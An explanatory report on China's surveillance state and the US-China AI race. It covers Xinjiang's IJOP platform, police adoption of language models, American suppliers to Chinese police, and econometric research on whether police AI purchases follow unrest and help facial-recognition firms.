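# China's surveillance state, the AI race and US-China cooperation

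## What the surveillance state and the AI race are

China operates the largest system of state surveillance in the world, and its companies are the main rivals of American ones in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, officials, executives and scholars have argued over whether the data and money that go into surveillance also strengthen China's AI industry. The answer matters for American policy towards Chinese firms, and for whether the two governments can work together on problems that neither can solve alone, such as climate change and the dangers of AI.

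### The surveillance state

A surveillance state routinely collects and combines data on its whole population for policing and political control. Having many cameras is not enough to make a country a surveillance state. The United States had an estimated 85 million surveillance cameras by 2021, as Ilaria Mazzocco noted in *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a 2022 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But private owners run many of those cameras, and some only record. Chinese police can combine records of faces, phones and movements, and they use them to track people the government regards as political risks as well as to catch criminals.

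Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, calls the purpose of China's surveillance state preventive repression. Pei told Kuo (2024), in *'The Sentinel State'*, that a dictatorship that waits for open resistance has to respond with arrests or troops, and the troops may not obey. Preventive repression uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop protests before they start.

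People still do most of this work. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that general informants probably number between 9.8 and 15.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, and that the two main watch lists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million names. Universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees share the work of surveillance, which keeps the secret police small. The main domestic security agency has perhaps 100,000 agents; at East Germany's ratio of secret police to citizens, it would have 8.4 million. The Chinese totals are rough because Pei pieced them together from local government yearbooks. Pei also cautions that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works in practice. Most of what they know comes from procurement records, which show what equipment the police bought but not how they used it.

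### The AI race

The AI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build and spread the most capable AI. President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, tied American leadership in AI to security and to "dominance across many domains". In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. But the Chinese government has also aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017.

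In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, uses the new term for the same technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. So the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" mentioned in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) is about AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything.

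Nobody has established that the AI race has a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI develops continuously, with no single threshold that would give one side permanent mastery. It cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, as a precedent. Without a finish line, calling a country "ahead" means little unless one specifies the measure, and there are at least three to choose from.

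The most familiar part of the AI race is the competition to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Testers compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in mathematics, programming and other fields. American models come out ahead, but the size of their lead is disputed. In May 2026, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi measured it in months in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, Trump claimed it was at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

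A country can also lead in diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy. This depends on how quickly and widely factories, hospitals and offices put AI to use, and the AI need only be good enough for the job. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is training for a sprint towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, when it should prepare for a marathon of diffusion. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan sees Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. Price also matters a good deal. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva cites an estimate that one Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, cost US$0.03 per benchmark test, against US$3.16 for the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

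Nobody has a good way to measure who is ahead in diffusion. For example, CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a growing number of American companies run Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These companies' use of AI counts as American diffusion, but it depends partly on Chinese products.

Another field is AI for security, which covers its use by police, intelligence services and armed forces. Leadership in this field depends on how much a government buys and what it allows itself to do, as well as on the quality of the software. A police force can match faces across a whole city with models far behind the frontier. China is strong in this field, but that is poor evidence about who has the best models. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*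 that Americans conflate such fields, so Chinese success in almost any area looks like proof that the gap at the frontier is closing.

### Facial recognition and language models

The same muddle has a technical side, because "AI" in China meant mostly one technology in the 2010s and means mostly another now.

Facial-recognition AI is a form of computer vision, the field of getting machines to interpret images. It identifies people by comparing images of their faces with a database. Engineers train the software on many photographs of each person until it converts any two pictures of the same person into similar strings of numbers. The system then computes a string for a passer-by on camera and searches the database, which might hold identity-card photographs, for the closest match. Training on more faces makes the system more accurate, especially if the photographs are reliably labelled and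 include odd angles and bad light. Police forces have many such photographs, and few private companies can collect as many on their own.

A language model is an AI system trained mostly on text that can write, reason, code and, as an agent, carry out tasks. Developers first train it on a large part of the public internet to predict the next fragment of a text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Training takes good text and code, skilled engineers and enormous compute (the processing power of specialised chips), but footage from street cameras helps little.

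Computer vision dominated the earlier period. Caixin Global's *Tech Firms Race to Enable Machines to See* (2018) reported that China had 146 computer-vision companies, more than in any other branch of its AI industry. They had raised 14.3 billion yuan (US$2.2 billion), or 23% of all funding for Chinese AI start-ups. KrASIA's *China's AI market size reaches USD 1.76 billion in 2018* cites figures from the market research firm IDC that put computer vision at US$750 million of that market, or about 43%. In April 2018 the facial-recognition company SenseTime became the world's most valuable AI start-up, valued at more than US$3 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *China is now home to the world's most valuable AI start-up* (2018).

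It is unclear how much of China's AI research concerned surveillance. According to a 2021 opinion column in the Taipei Times, more than half of the AI papers by Chinese teams in 2020 were in computer vision and pattern recognition, the disciplines most used in surveillance. But vision research also serves medicine, cars and much else. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted papers from 2015 to 2019 by task and estimated that only about 6% of China's computer-vision papers concerned the surveillance of people, close to the share in other regions. This figure may be too low, because it covers only papers in English, and CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* shows that Chinese police and military researchers publish overwhelmingly in Chinese.

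The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in late 2022. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, then quickly displaced computer vision as the industry's focus, according to Jiang's *Chinese facial recognition pioneer SenseTime pivots to GenAI in business revamp*. SenseTime reorganised itself around generative AI, while its older "smart cities" business lost revenue and staff (Caixin Global, 2025). Many of the newly prominent companies had never worked in surveillance. The youngest companies in a ranking of China's top 50 AI firms, covered by the state news agency in Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026), are Moonshot AI, Baichuan AI and StepFun. All three were founded in 2023 and build large generative models.

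Even before ChatGPT, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, described an "AI abstraction problem" to Klotz in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* He said people pick an example where China is strong, such as facial recognition, and assume that the strength carries over to AI in general. China received some 900 patents related to facial recognition in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. Yet Ding judged China behind on every measure except access to data, and doubted that facial recognition would do much for other industries. CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* also argues for comparing countries one subfield at a time.

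The opposite error is also possible. Mazzocco observed in 2022 that Chinese algorithms did very well in facial-recognition contests and less well in language, and suggested that the state's focus on surveillance might be leaving less public money for language research. That was a reasonable interpretation at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting how Chinese language models would perform three years later.

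Chinese authorities also use language models in police work. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), documents them using the models to automate censorship and extend surveillance. This is evidence that language models help the surveillance state, but it doesn't show whether they benefit from it in return.

### From police databases to AI talks

Chinese police digitised their records well before they had any useful AI. In the early 2000s the Ministry of Public Security was building the Golden Shield, a group of information systems covering crime, border crossings, traffic and more. Skynet, a network of urban cameras, followed in the mid-2000s. Pei told Kuo that facial recognition was still too immature for surveillance at that time. It was ready by 2016, when the government launched Sharp Eyes, which extended camera surveillance to the countryside.

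In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Ding thinks foreigners made too much of it, since local governments and private companies were already investing heavily and Beijing was partly following them. But Washington saw the plan as a challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American technology companies then used the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese firms.

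In 2019, the US Commerce Department began adding Chinese surveillance companies to its Entity List because their systems had helped police target Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. American firms need a licence to supply companies on the list. KrASIA reported that all four of China's leading facial-recognition companies were eventually listed, and CSIS counted 19 such firms on the list by mid-2022.

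The export controls of October 2022 limited sales of advanced chips to China. This reduced the compute available to any Chinese developer of frontier models, whether or not it sold surveillance cameras to the police. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. Qian believes that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock".

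Official US-China talks on AI resumed in 2026. Beijing announced a dialogue after Trump's visit in May, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

### Three claims

Much of the argument over this history comes down to three claims.

One claim is that surveillance strengthens Chinese AI. The economists David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who study Chinese procurement contracts, make a careful version of this claim about facial-recognition firms, while American commentators and executives tend to apply it to Chinese AI as a whole.

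Another claim is that democracies should therefore lead in AI. It comes mostly from American officials and the heads of American AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The "therefore" is questionable, because a person could doubt that surveillance has done much for Chinese AI and still want democracies to lead, out of fear of what an authoritarian government would do with the most capable systems.

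The last is that the rivals can still cooperate on shared problems. Climate and AI-safety researchers have long said so, and both governments now say so too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete. But The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May he doubted there would be any such talks if China were ahead.

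## How China's surveillance system turns data into police action

Chinese police run many overlapping surveillance systems, and most follow the same steps. Cameras, phones and officials collect data, and a database links it to a named person. Software then checks that person's record against a list or a rule, and an officer receives an instruction to act on the result.

### From a camera to a name

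Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains that the authorities can link vast databases through each person's national identity number, because citizens need an identity card for many public and private services.

In an Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) followed the Yangs, a family of farmers in Jiangsu province who dispute the seizure of their land. The government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in recent years to petition the central government, and masked men have seized them, often before they could leave. According to criminal charges sent to the family, the police spent about $37,000 stopping their "abnormal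 petitioning".

Much of the camera footage comes from Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes in the villages. Together they leave almost no blind spots, according to a Beijing scholar in an April 2026 Radio Free Asia report summarised by Chinascope. The South China Morning Post's *China's Sharp Eyes surveillance system puts the security focus on public shaming* describes a man in a Sichuan village who set fire to a pile of rubbish, after which a voice over a loudspeaker called his name and ordered him to put it out.

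Estimates of the number of cameras vary widely. Market researchers counted 176 million public and private cameras in 2016. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* gives about 200 million for public spaces alone. Kang cites analysts who estimate one camera for every two people, which would mean about 700 million.

Phones are often better than cameras for following a particular person. Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that if you travel from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where you are once you turn on your phone. In practice, the police concentrate on people on the watch lists. Pei said in WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that the system would break down if they tried to target everybody.

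In large cities, platforms known as "city brains" combine police data with municipal data. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to waste-disposal violations, and by 2021 it reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras. ASPI found a 2023 tender, won by the search company Baidu, for one of the town-level platforms beneath it. The tender required software that could recognise illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathers, but did not specify which crowds should trigger the alarm. In 2020 a police newspaper described how Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is how the police want the system to work, but they chose the example, so it may not be typical.

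### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Outsiders know the most about the system in Xinjiang because people leaked its documents and software. In 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they learned what the app prompts officials to do but not how the central computers work.

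The IJOP receives data from cameras, checkpoints, visitor records at housing estates and "wifi sniffers", which pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also monitors electricity use and petrol stations, and seems to draw on parcel records. Officials add details from home visits, including a person's height, blood type and car colour.

The rules for flagging people appear simple. Much of the platform seems to run on "if a, then b" statements: if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, investigate the driver. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. They include people who have returned from abroad, people whose households use an abnormal amount of electricity, people who seldom use their front door and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

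When the system flags someone, an app sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. If a man has stayed abroad "for too long", for example, the official receives the name of the country, the man's reason for leaving and his last recorded movement, and then questions him or his relatives. The app prompts the official to enter the man's contacts abroad and, if questioning him in person, to search his phone for banned software. The official then records whether the man seems suspicious. The app also scores officials on how well they complete these tasks.

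Facial recognition has a minor role in the app, where software from the Chinese company Face++ checks whether a face matches an identity photograph. On this evidence, the country's most intrusive surveillance system ran largely on linked records, simple rules and an enormous amount of labour, and did not need advanced AI.

A leaked official bulletin, published in translation as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), covers one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. The platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local officials that week. The officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

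Human Rights Watch (2020) also analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, and even then alleged no act of violence. They detained one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. The researchers called the number and reached her sister.

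The Chinese government called the 2017 documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. The government said the centres offered vocational training to prevent terrorism. The Aksu list, at least, has independent support, since Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the detainees as close relatives.

Xinjiang may not be the only region with such a platform. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC, the state military contractor behind the IJOP, built one for Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million yuan (about US$43 million). Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there use it.

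### What language models have added

ASPI's *The party's AI* is the most detailed account of what has changed since 2023. The report's conclusions are severe, and the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded it. But much of the evidence comes from Chinese tenders, state media and the agencies' own announcements. These sources are good evidence of what officials want from language models, but weaker evidence of how well the models work.

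Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek's models to their systems. The police of Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help them decide where to send officers. ASPI thinks such uses are at an early stage and that the models are probably most useful for sorting large amounts of data and flagging what needs a quick response from officials.

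Language models may have changed the work of prosecutors more. Since 2019 prosecutors in Shanghai have used the 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, to check evidence and estimate how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that the system weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, method or accuracy.

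In 2023 the Shanghai prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and in March 2025 they added DeepSeek. This newer system recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. The system's recommendations therefore also serve as a check on prosecutors, in addition to the usual human oversight of AI, in which a person checks the machine's decisions.

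Since 2024, judges in Shenzhen have had a system that drafts judgments from key information and decisions the judge confirms. It handles only civil and commercial cases so far, but the court plans to extend it to all types. China's Supreme People's Court says that AI will only assist judges and never make rulings.

Prisons are adopting language models too. Fujian province's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments, and to predict trends in their behaviour. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced an older kind of technology, a facial-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who look angry so that a psychologist can intervene.

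Commercial models work poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan because so few customers want those languages. The state is therefore paying for models in both, and in Mongolian and Korean, to monitor opinion in text, audio and video. ASPI found that officials were already testing some of these models.

Online censorship is further along, with AI systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. Companies still need people to catch satire, coded speech and topics that have just become sensitive. ASPI, which reviewed more than 100 job postings for this work, expects companies to need fewer human censors as models improve.

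### Where the system breaks down

Police departments still struggle to combine their data. ASPI judges that sharing it across agencies and regions, and acting on it in real time, is at least as hard as collecting it. Even the IJOP may have been cut off from the rest of the country. Human Rights Watch noticed that officials looking for a missing person could enter that he "has left Xinjiang", information that a platform connected to other provinces would presumably already have. The 2017 bulletin lists similar problems: some of the people flagged had moved away, some had died, and others were using a phone or identity card in someone else's name.

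False alarms were also common. A former police officer in Xinjiang checked identity cards and found that cameras often misidentified people. Leaked emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the software had classed as high-risk. Yet superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", a former government engineer said to Kang.

Officials in Xinjiang also recorded checks in the software that they hadn't done properly. One told Human Rights Watch that there were too many to do, so officials asked villagers leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. Local leaders may also buy technology for appearance's sake, to show their superiors that they are keeping up. Hangzhou and Weiyuan both announced in February 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, only weeks after the company released R1, so they had little time to find out whether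 it helped.

Equipment is also expensive to maintain. Local governments pay 85% of China's domestic security budget, and many are short of money. Pei told Cheung that facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning because China is so dusty, and predicted that a weak economy would hurt high-tech surveillance first.

Pei's book *The Sentinel State* puts people at the centre of the surveillance system. China has only about 2 million uniformed police, according to The Diplomat (2024). They get help from neighbourhood "grid attendants", each responsible for about 1,000 residents, and from millions of informants. But Pei calculated from local government reports that informants supply an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, so at least 60% supply nothing. He suspects that many people agree to inform because refusing is risky, and then avoid spying on their neighbours.

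The protests against COVID lockdowns in November 2022 showed that the surveillance system was poor at predicting unrest from people it did not already suspect, but very good at finding them afterwards. The police did not expect the protests because the protesters were not on the watch lists. Many protesters wore masks and hoods to defeat the cameras, but they brought their phones. Pei told WBUR that the police used location data to work out who had been there and visited them, and that the protests were over within 48 hours.

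### Cameras and public safety

The Chinese government defends surveillance as protection against crime and terrorism. Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including deadly riots in 2009 and the bombing of a market in 2014. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects privacy, does not target any ethnic group and uses technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It called the United States "a true surveillance state". Human Rights Watch says Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the definitions can cover "abnormal" beards. If so, the number of arrests is a poor measure of the threat.

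The evidence on ordinary crime is more favourable to the government. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, published in the Journal of Development Economics, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, so the economists focused on differences in camera numbers that arose because some cities already had camera manufacturers. Crime fell significantly more steeply in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime committed in public view. By a rough calculation, preventing one crime cost about $6,373, which the economists consider highly cost-effective.

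This method works only if camera manufacturers affect local crime through cameras alone. If cities with these manufacturers also had better job markets, for example, some of the fall in crime might have happened anyway. The effect was larger for visible crimes, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole fall.

Cameras can also deter crime without a larger surveillance system behind them. Gómez, Mejía and Tobon (2021), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, studied Medellín, Colombia, where the authorities placed cameras almost at random. Crimes and arrests both fell, although the city had not increased its capacity to monitor the cameras and could not use the footage in prosecutions. So the Chinese results support the use of street cameras but do little to justify watch lists or the tracking of petitioners.

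Many residents feel safer with cameras. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* combined procurement records from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey, and found that 10% more camera spending per person was associated with a rise of 0.2 units in perceived safety. Migrants from other parts of China felt safer only if they had strong social ties, according to the University of Oxford. Some people see little benefit. A man in Shandong complained that the cameras often fail to help with thefts, damaged cars or even missing children, according to Chinascope.

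### Privacy law

China's strict privacy law restricts companies much more than the police. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company needs consent or another legal ground to handle personal data, and serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue. The law also covers state bodies, but they need not tell people about data collection if notice would impede their official duties. Instead of those fines, a state body that breaks the law faces an order to correct its conduct and disciplinary action against the staff responsible.

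The facial-recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 also restrict businesses more than the police. A business may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would serve, so a resident can insist on using a key card at the gate of a housing estate. Any organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people has to register with the authorities. Facial-recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have a visible sign. The police can easily meet that test, and residents have no similar right to opt out of Skynet. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator.

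### American suppliers

American companies sold the Chinese police much of the technology used to build this system. The AP's evidence includes more than 20,000 leaked emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, and over 4,000 procurement bids, according to The Tribune. Classified blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield. Valentin Weber, who studied the police's use of American technology, told Kang that China's own capability at the time "was close to zero".

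The IJOP ran on software derived from an American company's product. IBM acquired i2, a program for finding connections in police data, in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to the Chinese police. Landasoft then wrote its own version, which was used in the IJOP. A project manager admitted in an email that this version was "developed based on i2". IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015.

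Other companies supplied parts. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, until the US imposed sanctions. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its official WeChat account. Nvidia told Kang that it does not make surveillance systems or work with the Chinese police. IBM, Dell and Intel said they follow export-control rules, and IBM dismissed any past dealings with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions".

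The companies may well be right about the law. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States banned exports of police equipment to China, but the ban did not account for general-purpose products such as databases and servers. Raj Bhala, a trade-law scholar at the University of Kansas, said such sales might or might not be violations.

Part of the money that China spent on surveillance used to go to American technology companies instead of Chinese ones. American sales slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public anger over Xinjiang. The police still use Intel and Nvidia chips and pay contractors to maintain older American equipment, but Chinese companies have built on the American systems and replaced some of them.

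## How police contracts and camera footage help Chinese AI firms

As Chinese companies took over work from American suppliers, they gained the police as a customer and may also have gained access to police footage. Economists at MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics have tried to measure how much this helped the companies.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that starts when police buy facial-recognition AI after local unrest. The AI makes further unrest less likely, and the contract helps the supplier develop more software, some of which the police can buy later. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines why contracts help suppliers, and in particular whether government data has an effect of its own.

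Police contracts could help a firm in two ways. They bring in revenue and give the firm a reason to build new products (the demand channel). They may also let its engineers train software on police footage (the data channel). The difference matters because any rich government can create demand, but few collect as many images of faces as China's does.

### The records behind the estimates

The economists started with 2,997,105 procurement contracts that all levels of the Chinese government issued between 2013 and 2019. They then used a business database to identify 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. By matching the two lists, they found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, a category that includes local police, border control and the units that run "smart city" systems. Only 1,095 of the firms (14%) won any of these contracts, with an average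 of about 26 each.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told a CSIS panel in July 2022 that about 8,000 firms seemed like a lot, and that eight large companies dominated the field. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, camera makers such as Hikvision, and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. The many minor firms on the list don't spoil the results, since the economists mostly compare each firm with its own past. But because of them, the average effect may be a poor guide to what happened at SenseTime.

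For unrest, the economists used GDELT, a project that has computers read news reports from around the world and sort the events in them by type. It gave them 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. "Unrest" is a broad label here. Only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. (A prefecture is an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings.)

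The data omit events that no news outlet reports, which is a worry because China censors its press. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not censored news of local unrest. They also got similar results when they analyzed protests, demands and threats separately, although censors presumably care more about some of these than others.

### Unrest and police purchases

To find out whether the police buy AI in response to unrest, the economists estimated this equation:

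AI(i,t+1) = β·Unrest(i,t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t)·X(i) + ε(i,t)

Here AI(i,t+1) is the facial-recognition AI that public security agencies in prefecture i buy in quarter t+1, and Unrest(i,t) is the unrest there in quarter t. The term γ(i) accounts for anything permanent about the prefecture, such as being a port, and α(t) accounts for anything that affects the whole country in a given quarter, such as a new national surveillance programme. X(i) stands for local income, population and tax revenue, whose influence can change over time, and ε(i,t) is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If β is positive, a prefecture that has more unrest than usual in one quarter buys more AI than usual in the next.

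Beraja and colleagues found that one standard deviation more unrest led to about 0.20 standard deviations more AI purchases in the next quarter. The standard deviation, which measures how much a quantity typically varies, was 18.5 events a quarter for unrest. If purchases are counted simply as contracts, the estimate means that about 18 extra events led to about 0.7 extra contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, and most never come near 18, so the result mainly describes places with a great deal of unrest.

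The timing fits a response to unrest. Police purchases of AI were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones had desk jobs. These changes suggest that the police bought the software to use it, not just for show.

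Still, something else could cause both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more land disputes and also a police force with more money for software. Controlling for income and tax revenue addresses part of this problem, but not unmeasured causes.

The economists therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that affects unrest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. Suppose workers in two cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city while they protest in the other. The difference in unrest is due to luck, so if the police in the second city then buy more AI, the unrest is the likely reason.

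China is too large and varied for one weather measure to predict unrest everywhere. The economists took 18 measures, including rain, wind, fog and visibility, and used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The most useful combinations involved thunder, and most also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using this method, they found that one standard deviation more unrest led to 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations more AI purchases.

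This estimate could be wrong because bad weather might affect purchases in some other way, for example by hurting the local economy or damaging equipment that the police then replace. The economists controlled for income and tax revenue, which hardly changed the result, and found that local weather by itself did not predict purchases.

The size of the estimate is also in doubt, because the procedure divides the data at random and the result depends partly on the division. The figures of 0.35 to 0.38 come from a single division. When the economists repeated the procedure with 100 different ones, the median estimate was 0.241, as they report in a footnote. That is much closer to the 0.20 they got without using the weather, so 0.20 to 0.25 is probably a better summary of the evidence than the higher figures.

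These purchases were mostly local decisions, which Triolo thought was the most interesting part of the research. Police departments looked for products to buy when they had a problem on their streets. Paul Mozur of the New York Times, who was on the same panel, agreed only in part. He said national police documents specify in great detail what the cameras should be able to do, but some departments are slow to act on them and may not do so until there is a big protest.

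### Whether the software reduces unrest

The police buy AI where there has been unrest, so prefectures with a lot of AI could have more unrest than those with little, even if the AI worked very well. Comparing the two would therefore be misleading, and the economists "cannot directly estimate the effect" of AI on unrest, as quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. They instead tested whether AI weakens the connection between weather and unrest.

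Imagine two prefectures on a day when the weather makes protest more likely. In one, the police have bought very little AI, and in the other they have bought a lot. If the software works, the same weather should lead to less unrest in the second prefecture. The equation for this test is:

Unrest(i,t) = β₁·AIstock(i,t−1) + β₂·Weather(i,t) + β₃·Weather(i,t)×AIstock(i,t−1) + fixed effects and controls

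AIstock is all the AI that the prefecture's public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The coefficient β₂ is the effect of favourable weather in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and β₃ is the change in that effect when the stock is larger. The estimates were 0.92 and −0.23 respectively, so one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter.

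This result is less certain than the one about purchases. The estimate of −0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, which makes it statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the standard 5% level. When the economists control for population, the estimate becomes −0.27 and is significant at 5%. The estimate has also shrunk since the 2021 working paper, which CSIS summarised for policymakers. That version found that AI cut the effect of weather by half.

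Several checks support the idea that the police's AI helped suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest. Neither did a history of unrest or the career prospects of local leaders, who might crack down harder if they hoped for promotion. AI and cameras worked best together. An increase of one standard deviation in both reduced the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, even though they seem to reduce ordinary crime.

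The main weakness is that the stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not random. After a protest, a police department may buy software and also recruit informants, detain the organisers or pressure their families. Controlling for police hiring left the result almost unchanged, but hiring records don't include informants. If Pei is right that people still do most of the surveillance, some of the apparent effect of AI may come from more informants.

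According to Mozur's reporting, the police load pictures of perhaps 300 people from their watch lists into software that records each time a camera seems to detect one of them. They then set alarms that alert officers when, for instance, a known petitioner appears near a railway station. The officers try to catch the person before the train leaves for Beijing.

Mozur described an 80-year-old, Mr Jiang, who had been petitioning for 60 years. On a recent trip to Beijing, he left at night with his phone off and paid cash for a car. He then took a train but got off before Beijing because he thought his ticket would alert the police there. He continued by bus and private car, got out of one car before a checkpoint where bus passengers have to show identification, and got through. Since then, the police have come to his house whenever he turns off his phone. This shows how effective the alarms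 can be, but his alarm relies on his phone and doesn't involve facial recognition.

Triolo asked what AI adds, given how capable the Chinese police already were. He recalled Mozur's earlier story about police glasses that supposedly identified people on sight. The glasses had little real capability, but officers could wave them at suspects, who might believe that the police knew everything. Mozur said that some departments are extremely good with the new systems and others are terrible. An average effect of the kind the economists estimate could therefore combine a large effect in Hangzhou with none in a poorer city.

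### What police demand does for suppliers

The economists measured the firms' innovation by counting the software they registered. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the records seem thorough. They include all 103 releases listed in the investor prospectus of Megvii, one of the largest facial-recognition companies.

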